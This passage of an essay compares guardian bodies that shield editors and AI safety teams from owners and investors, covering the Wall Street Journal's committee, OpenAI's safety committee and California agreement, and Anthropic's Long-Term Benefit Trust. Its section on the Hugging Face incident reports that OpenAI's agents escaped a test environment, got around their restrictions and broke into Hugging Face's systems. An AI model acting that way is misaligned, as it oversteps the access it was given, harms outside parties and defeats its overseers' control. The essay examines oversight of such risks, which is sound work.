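
The Journal's agreement seems to have provided for part of what happened to Evans. It covered "constructive termination", in which an employer makes a job so much worse that the employee leaves, and listed pay cuts and changes of duties as examples.

News Corporation took over in December 2007 and installed Robert Thomson as publisher and Les Hinton as chief executive of Dow Jones. In April 2008 Thomson and Hinton met Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, and suggested that it might be better to have their own person running the newspaper, according to the Journal's report, which Talking Biz News quotes. Brauchli resigned about ten days later.

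The committee knew nothing of this until 21 April, when Murdoch telephoned each member, as CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) recounts. The resignation became public the next day. Brauchli had reported no problems at the committee's regular meeting in February. The committee complained that learning of the resignation afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, but concluded that it had no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli.

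Brauchli maintained that he didn't have to report a voluntary resignation, and the agreement didn't mention one. He also said that the new owners had not imposed political or business views on the paper's coverage and should be able to choose their own editor.

The protection failed in the conversation between Brauchli and his two superiors. The agreement required the committee's approval to remove an editor, but it didn't require the company to tell the committee before asking one to leave. That left it to Brauchli to appeal to the committee, and he instead left quietly with a payoff. CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed* (2008) argues that the committee could have acted anyway, since Thomson's arrival had already changed the editor's job and the committee's duty was to the newspaper rather than to Brauchli. This seems right, because the committee had investigators available and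 didn't need to wait for a complaint.

The committee then reprimanded Hinton and Thomson for not consulting it. WARC reports that in the same week the committee called Thomson an "excellent choice" to succeed the editor he had helped to ease out. In 2011, during a phone-hacking scandal at Murdoch's British papers, two senators complained that the committee seemed to have ruled out any wider inquiry at Dow Jones, despite its right to see all the company's records. The Senate Commerce Committee published their letter in *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*. According to Business Wire, the Journal still needed its editorial committee's approval to appoint its two top editors as of March 2026.

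A better agreement would require the owner to notify the guardians before discussing an editor's departure, and would suspend any resignation or payoff until the guardians had questioned the editor in private. A demoralised editor could still leave, but the guardians would hear the reasons in time to act on them.

### What new owners change

Murdoch's purchase affected what the Journal published. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2018) compared the Journal with The New York Times before and after the sale, using every front-page story and editorial over 27 months. After the sale, the Journal's front page carried markedly more political news relative to the Times's, but the amount of politics on its opinion pages didn't change. More political news isn't necessarily worse news, and Murdoch had been open about wanting a broader paper.

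Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, found a clearer political shift in television. They used transcripts from 743 local stations to compare those that Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, bought in 2017 with others in the same markets. Sinclair increased the share of time spent on national politics by about 3 percentage points, roughly a quarter, and moved coverage to the right. The stations lost a few viewers, so Sinclair probably wasn't just giving its audience what it wanted.

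Owners don't always use their power. In 2015 the Journal was investigating Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Murdoch had invested about $125 million. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, asked him to stop the story. He declined, saying he trusted his editors, and he lost almost all of his investment. The committee may deserve some credit, or Murdoch may have thought a paper known for suppressing stories would be worth less.

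### The Washington Post and CBS News

Two recent American cases involve owners who had made no such promises. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned The Washington Post since 2013. In October 2024, days before the presidential election, he stopped the paper from endorsing a candidate after its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. An executive of Bezos's rocket company met Donald Trump the same day. Bezos wrote that he hadn't known about the meeting and that there was no deal. He argued that endorsements change few votes but make readers think a paper is biased, and conceded that he should have made the change earlier.

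In February 2025 Bezos went further and told the opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets every day. He argued that these two views were underserved and that readers could find others on the internet. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned. A year later, after heavy losses, the Post laid off about a third of its staff.

American newspaper owners have traditionally had a say in their opinion pages, so Bezos didn't violate an established limit there. The layoffs also affected the newsroom, and they show how much an owner can change through the budget without interfering with any story.

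Paramount, the parent company of CBS News, needed government approval for a merger with the film company Skydance while Trump was suing it over the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Harris. The programme's executive producer, Bill Owens, resigned in April 2025, saying that he could no longer make independent decisions. In July Paramount paid $16 million to settle the case, which many lawyers thought it would win, and regulators approved the merger about three weeks later. Paramount insisted that the settlement and the merger approval were unrelated, and one of its chief executives told shareholders that companies settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

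The new owner, David Ellison, then bought The Free Press, an opinion and news site, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News, reporting directly to him. Ellison said he wanted to win the trust of the broad political middle. In December 2025 Weiss held back a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador to which the US government had deported migrants. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, called the decision political and said the company's lawyers had already cleared the report. Weiss replied that it wasn't ready and needed more from the administration. CBS broadcast it in January.

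Editors often hold stories back, sometimes rightly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Weiss was exercising independent judgment or anticipating the owner's wishes. A rule against owners giving instructions wouldn't settle that question, because an owner who can choose the editor may never need to give any.

### What European law requires

Most of the European Media Freedom Act took effect in August 2025. It requires companies that provide news to take the measures they "deem appropriate" to let editors decide freely within the outlet's established editorial line. The companies must also disclose owners' conflicts of interest that could affect the news. Authorities assessing a media merger must consider the safeguards for editorial independence. Britain obtained Murdoch's promises at that stage in 1981.

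The Act gives editors only limited protection from owners, because each company chooses its own measures and the owner can set the editorial line. Bezos's instructions to the opinion section might well have been legal under it. The Act protects public broadcasters more strongly, because it lets governments dismiss a broadcaster's head early only in exceptional cases.

### Reputation, resignation and readers

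Most newspaper editors have no independent directors or special law to protect them, yet many owners leave them alone. One reason is that a paper's reputation is a large part of what the owner paid for. Another is that journalists can resign and tell the public why. In 2015 Peter Oborne, the chief political commentator of Britain's Daily Telegraph, resigned and published an article elsewhere accusing the paper of playing down stories about HSBC to keep the bank's advertising. The Telegraph denied it, but other papers investigated.

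An editor can sanction an owner by resigning publicly, but the editor loses the job, can do this only once, and leaves the owner to choose the replacement. The sanction is also much weaker if the editor accepts money to keep quiet. CJR contrasts Brauchli's paid exit with two editors of the Los Angeles Times, John Carroll and Dean Baquet, who resisted their owners without any committee to support them.

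Readers can also punish an owner. NPR reported that more than 250,000 people cancelled their Washington Post subscriptions after the paper dropped the endorsement. Bezos didn't back down, but the next owner might take the risk more seriously. However, readers can react only to what they notice. They could see that the endorsement was missing, but the car owners in Beattie and colleagues' study had no way of knowing that their paper hadn't covered a recall.

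An AI company's safety team has some of this protection. Its members have scarce skills and can easily find other work, and a company that drives them out may have more trouble recruiting. They can also resign publicly. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, did so in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Oborne could publish his evidence, but a researcher who leaves an AI company usually has to keep its test results confidential, so outsiders must take the complaint largely on trust.

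Customers offer safety teams even less protection. They can see the model a company releases but not the warnings it overruled, and no rival can run the same tests on a model that only its developer has. Customers may also want the opposite of what the safety team wants. Readers left The Washington Post because they thought its owner had interfered, whereas users threatened to leave OpenAI because it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

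## OpenAI: a nonprofit committee that can stop a release

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and no investor or employee could vote its members out. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Five days later, plans were in place for Altman to return and for three of those four directors to leave the board.

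Nobody had legally overruled the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety hadn't prompted the dismissal. Even so, the episode is the clearest test so far of whether guardians at an AI company can enforce a valid decision that threatens other people's money.

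### How the staff reversed the board

Many employees held units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's future profits. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of these at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Three days after the dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee.

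Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Employees who walk out usually lose their salaries, colleagues and tools, but Microsoft could replace all three because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had rights to much of its technology. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but almost nobody would have been left working there. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal.

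Employees had reasons besides money to revolt. The directors barely explained the dismissal, and many employees trusted Altman more than a board they hardly knew. Microsoft was also aggrieved, because it had invested billions and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. The revolt may have corrected a mistake, but staff could make the same threat against a sound decision that cost them as much money, and the board's legal powers would help it no more than they did then.

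Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month, regardless of the nonprofit's formal control.

### From advice to approval

The new board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI's announcement (2024). That September, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay a release. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to make AI systems robust.

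Three months later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would run itself as a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. California and Delaware could resist because states supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity". By May 2025 OpenAI had conceded the main point. It promised in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would keep control of the company (OpenAI, 2025).

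### The agreement with California, paragraph by paragraph

California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI that October, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Six of the memorandum's paragraphs bear most directly on safety decisions.

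Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. On these issues, OpenAI's directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must.

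This is a much stricter duty, though the mission is broad enough that directors could still consider commercial reasons. A director could sincerely argue that an early release benefits humanity because it pays for later research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The change may have little legal effect, because the agreement relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, but it doesn't help a director who wants to argue for delay.

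Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. Executives therefore need the committee's agreement, not just its advice. The details come from that contract, the committee's earlier practice and a September 2024 board resolution.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The chair may still attend all of that board's meetings and see whatever its members regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety. Kolter, the chair, can thus hear the case for a launch without owing shareholders any duty. The rule applies only to the chair. The other members in September 2024, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all sit on the company's board as well.

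Under paragraph 11, the committee may require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Executives therefore can't guarantee a launch by loosening the thresholds. But the paragraph mentions halting only releases. It doesn't specify whether the committee can stop a training run or stop the company's own researchers from using a model, although paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of development as well as deployment.

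Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement on its own. A doctor who depends on a management company has no comparable protection. But the nonprofit has to ask for the support, and the people who provide it may still work for the company.

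Paragraph 14 gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. This director didn't have to join the safety committee.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two public officials can therefore act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, whereas Oregon's law on medical practices relies heavily on doctors to sue. Disputes over the California agreement go to San Francisco's superior court.

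### Two delays and no pushback

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which delayed models too. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

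Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee used its powers. Those details would help show whether executives accepted the delays because they respect the committee's authority or because the delays were short and cost the company little. Cancelling a finished model would be a much harder test of the committee's power, as would a dispute in which staff sided with the executives.

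A halted release should at least be easier to defend than the board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. It leaves the chief executive in place and probably won't wipe out the value of anyone's shares, so employees have less reason to threaten to leave.

### Where commercial influence can still get in

| Channel of influence | Protection in the agreement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors | Almost the same people sit on both boards, and shareholders can remove some of the company's directors |
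| Pay and ownership | Directors may not consider shareholders' finances on safety issues | Some directors run businesses that deal with OpenAI, and the nonprofit gains when the company's value rises |
| Budget and staff | The company must support the nonprofit free of charge | No minimum staff or budget for the committee |
| Information | The chair sees what the company's board sees | Managers decide what reaches that board |
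| The power to write the rules | The committee can stop a release that the rules allow | The company writes the rules, and the agreement doesn't define "safety and security" |
| The power to abolish the firewall | Neither side can end the agreement alone | The nonprofit's board may give up its controlling shares |

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them becomes "effectively meaningless". The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give these directors a mandatory yearly training session on their duties to each board.

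The overlap helps because directors who attend the company's meetings will know more about its models than outsiders would. But they have to approve a launch plan as company directors and then, perhaps in the same week, judge it on behalf of the nonprofit.

The company's shareholders can also remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it. Issuing new shares dilutes the nonprofit's stake and reduces the support needed from other shareholders. Not For Private Gain calculates that the stake may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, in which case 86% of the other shares would be enough.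 This vote gives investors on that scale fairly modest protection against a board that ignores them, and they can't use it to remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, where the safety committee sits.

Not For Private Gain also objects to the directors' business ties. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The coalition counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Under the agreement, the company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

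These ties differ in strength. A large bank has a lot to lose from an unsafe model and probably doesn't need a new one right away, so a director's tie to such a customer may even make the director more careful. A company that sells products built on OpenAI's models has more reason to want the next one early.

The nonprofit has a financial interest in the company's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors can't keep the money, but they can spend it on curing diseases or other good causes, and someone who cares about those causes may find that a better reason to hurry than personal profit.

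The committee may also lack the staff to check what the company tells it. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone there works on overseeing the company. OpenAI may well lend the committee staff without announcing it. But Taylor's testimony in the Musk case suggests that the nonprofit's leaders don't see overseeing the company as its main job. Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

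Outsiders can't judge how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates it nor the 2024 resolution that lists the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a safety and security decision. A model's release surely qualifies, but the computing budget for monitoring or a contract with the Pentagon might not. Investors also have reason to dislike this vagueness, because the committee could stretch an undefined term to cover almost any product decision.

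The firewall's last weakness is that the nonprofit's board is free to end it by giving up the controlling shares. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but it doesn't need the attorney general's permission. In that time the state could go to court, as it could over any misuse of charitable assets. The nonprofit's directors also choose their own successors, which makes it hard for an outside group to capture the board or to correct it.

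OpenAI views the arrangement more favourably. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", and credited the two attorneys general with strengthening the framework.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

The committee faced a much harder challenge in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own models, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

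OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's own reports, says that staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

Each of these was a safety decision, but no public record shows whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. In September, TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents and got no reply, according to a Ukrainian version of its report, Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Kolter hadn't commented publicly either.

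If the committee knew in June that agents were getting around their restrictions, it showed poor judgment by letting the tests continue. It seems more likely that the committee didn't know, since OpenAI's own engineers took weeks to understand what they were seeing. In that case, paragraph 10 would have made little difference. It entitles the chair to the information the company's directors receive, which wouldn't include a warning that nobody had sent. Similarly, the Wall Street Journal's committee had a right to see every record at Dow Jones, but it still learned from the owner that the paper's editor was leaving.

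The committee could require staff to notify it directly of certain events, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, without waiting for executives to decide that the event is important. It may already have such a rule, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

The incident also happened before any release. Kolter's two formal delays involved models being prepared for release, when a review date gives the committee an obvious moment to object. Training and testing are continuous, and part-time directors can't approve each run, so they have to set conditions for those stages in advance and rely on someone to report when staff break them.

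Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8 because of this and other incidents. That seems premature. The paragraph prohibits directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, and a company can make a terrible safety decision without doing so, for instance because tired engineers misread a warning. Proving a breach would require evidence of what the directors considered. The coalition's doubts about paragraph 13, on resources, are better supported, since a committee with its own investigators might have heard about the problem in June.

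### A second director and a missing report

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who has no vote on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He also joined the safety committee, which the agreement hadn't required, and is allowed to observe the company's board meetings.

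Christiano seems unlikely to approve releases just to be agreeable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, though he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took it. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but that is hard to do while the committee's decisions stay private.

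Christiano's appointment added more to the committee's expertise than to its independence. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. If the committee's other members haven't changed since 2024, Kolter and Christiano are only two of its five members, and OpenAI hasn't explained whether the committee decides by majority vote. Christiano also kept a job advising the US government on AI, so the committee has another part-time member. To prevent a conflict of interest, he must stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job.

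The agreement also requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI hadn't published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since the first anniversary passed in late October. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the committee used its powers, what staff it has and how it learned of the Hugging Face incident. The agreement requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report that hardly mentions the committee.

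### The attorneys general respond

Well before the incident, critics were pressing Bonta to act. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, as the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced.

After the incident, officials from other states acted first. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter from a coalition of states, and Alabama opened its own investigation later that month. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states had told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it met their conditions. They did not need the 2025 agreement to do this, because consumer protection law already gave them grounds.

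Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as part of a broader inquiry into the hacking risks of its models. On 16 November he sued. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out. It also cited the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

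The claims in that account don't include a breach of the 2025 agreement, even though Bonta negotiated it and could enforce it in the same court. He may have found the general law easier to use, because a public nuisance case depends on the danger a company has created, while a case under paragraph 8 would depend on what a few directors had in mind. The agreement gives his office regular meetings with the company's senior staff and with the nonprofit's committee on mission and strategy, but not with the safety committee. If the suit goes ahead, lawyers may be able to ask what the safety committee knew, and the answers could become public.

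### What a share offering would change

OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) describes a possible stock market debut in 2027, and the company's finance chief told employees in August that OpenAI would go public that year or sooner.

A public offering needn't weaken the committee. The nonprofit can keep its controlling shares, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create any other shares that can elect directors. Not For Private Gain still calls on OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the committee's contract, will survive. New investors might reasonably want the same confirmation before buying shares in a company whose products a committee can halt. American securities law generally requires a company to file its important contracts when it sells shares to the public, so the offering could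 make public what the approval right covers.

A listing would also change the incentives of the staff, whose revolt decided the outcome in 2023. Employees would see the cost of a halted release in the share price the same day, which could make them angrier at the committee. But they could also sell their shares gradually and invest the money elsewhere, which would leave much less of their wealth dependent on any one decision.

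## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the directors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI, and public investors got almost no say in running the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of outsiders, elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot stop a release. Executives decide what to release, and the directors supervise them.

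### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed for its share offering in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who used to chair the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, as a trustee, but he wasn't on the October list.

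Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four trustees built their reputation in AI safety, though Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A background in AI safety matters less here than it would at OpenAI, because picking a good director takes different skills from judging whether a model is safe. But the trustees also have to notice when their directors are getting a safety decision wrong.

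The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and must tell the board's nominating committee about an appointment in advance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Advance notice lets an executive argue against a candidate before the trustees commit, though it doesn't give the executive a veto.

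Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's arrangements are designed to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, so they should lose no money if a launch is delayed. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, owns roughly a quarter of the company it oversees.

Under the safety framework Anthropic published in October 2024, the chief executive and the company's safety officer had to send the trust their decision to deploy a powerful new model, with the evidence behind it, before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework. The company's charter separately required it to warn the trust before certain other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops. Neither rule gave the trustees a vote, so if they objected, they had to act through the directors.

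### Four directors out of seven

The trust owns one share of a special class, Class T. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since February 2026 that has meant four out of seven. The founders can elect the other three.

If the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can tell the directors. If the directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can dismiss the chief executive or order him to wait. The model could easily be released before this process is finished. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss version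 of a Wall Street Journal article, claims that the trust can stop company decisions. That seems true only indirectly, through the trust's power to change the board.

The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks, because one of its four seats is conditional. A Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. So the trust fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and employees may decide the seventh. Many of them own shares that would lose value if the board delayed a model. They may be able to reverse their board by voting on this seat, without having to threaten to walk out as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

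The trust has been slow to use its power to elect directors. Jay Kreps, who held one of its four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. For about five months, the trust therefore had three directors, the same number as shareholders, instead of the majority it was entitled to elect. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties.

The directors don't have to do what the trustees want. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance the interests of shareholders and others with its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If a safety delay would cost $2 billion, they have to weigh the loss, but the law doesn't specify how heavily. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore such a loss, because they may consider only the mission on safety questions.

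Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Both held seats that the trust fills. Unlike the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, they have the same duty to shareholders as the rest of the board.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's filing describes five classes of stock, and only Class A was on sale to the public.

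| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | No |
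| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created Class F for the listing. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still keep control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F vote, it splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

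KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once. Most large American companies have moved away from staggered terms because they make boards less responsive to shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could still elect the majority after the founders are gone.

### Who could overrule the trust

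*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers, describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Its designers also let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the same lawyers describing this power as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

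The effect of this override power depends on who holds it. The Anthropic charter that loops examined in early October 2026 didn't let other shareholders overrule the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time. The thresholds quoted online come from older charters, and the founders' new share changes what any threshold would mean.

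On general matters, the founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the votes and all the Class A shares together have 49.9%. If a vote to end the trust worked the same way, outside investors could not win it without the founders, because all the Class A votes together fall short of half. The founders would also need Class A votes to reach a supermajority, about a third of them for a two-thirds threshold and about three-fifths for an 80% threshold.

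The founders already have some of these votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic has around 18 billion shares, judging by its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price, at least a third of which are non-voting Class N. The founders therefore have about 14% of the Class A votes, which would take them more than two-fifths of the way from 50.1% to two-thirds.

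If only Class A shares counted, outside investors could reach 80% without the founders, but they would need more than 90% of the votes the founders don't hold.

Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This would give the override power to the people the trust is supposed to supervise and their staff. Anthropic's trustees are harder to replace than a friendly physician, but a trustee who expects the founders and staff to agree may feel nearly as constrained.

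Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else acquires the trust's share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. But the new holder would elect most of the directors and might not care whether they followed those rules.

### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Investors have a serious argument for an override power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, set it out in May, before the listing. They are writing about guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

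1. A mission like benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company can't give guardians good incentives to pursue it.
2. If investors can't replace the guardians either, the guardians answer only to themselves.
3. Such guardians may do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. This is the usual criticism.
4. They may also do too much. Costing investors money is sometimes the price of the mission, but guardians can harm investors and set back the mission as well.
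5. This happened at both companies whose investors had no way to remove the guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.
6. If a large majority of investors can dismiss the guardians, the guardians will probably avoid such decisions, and investors can get rid of them if they don't.

In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, and agreed to let independent directors control the Ben & Jerry's board and choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever ran the operations and finances. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

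In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream. Customers organised counterboycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

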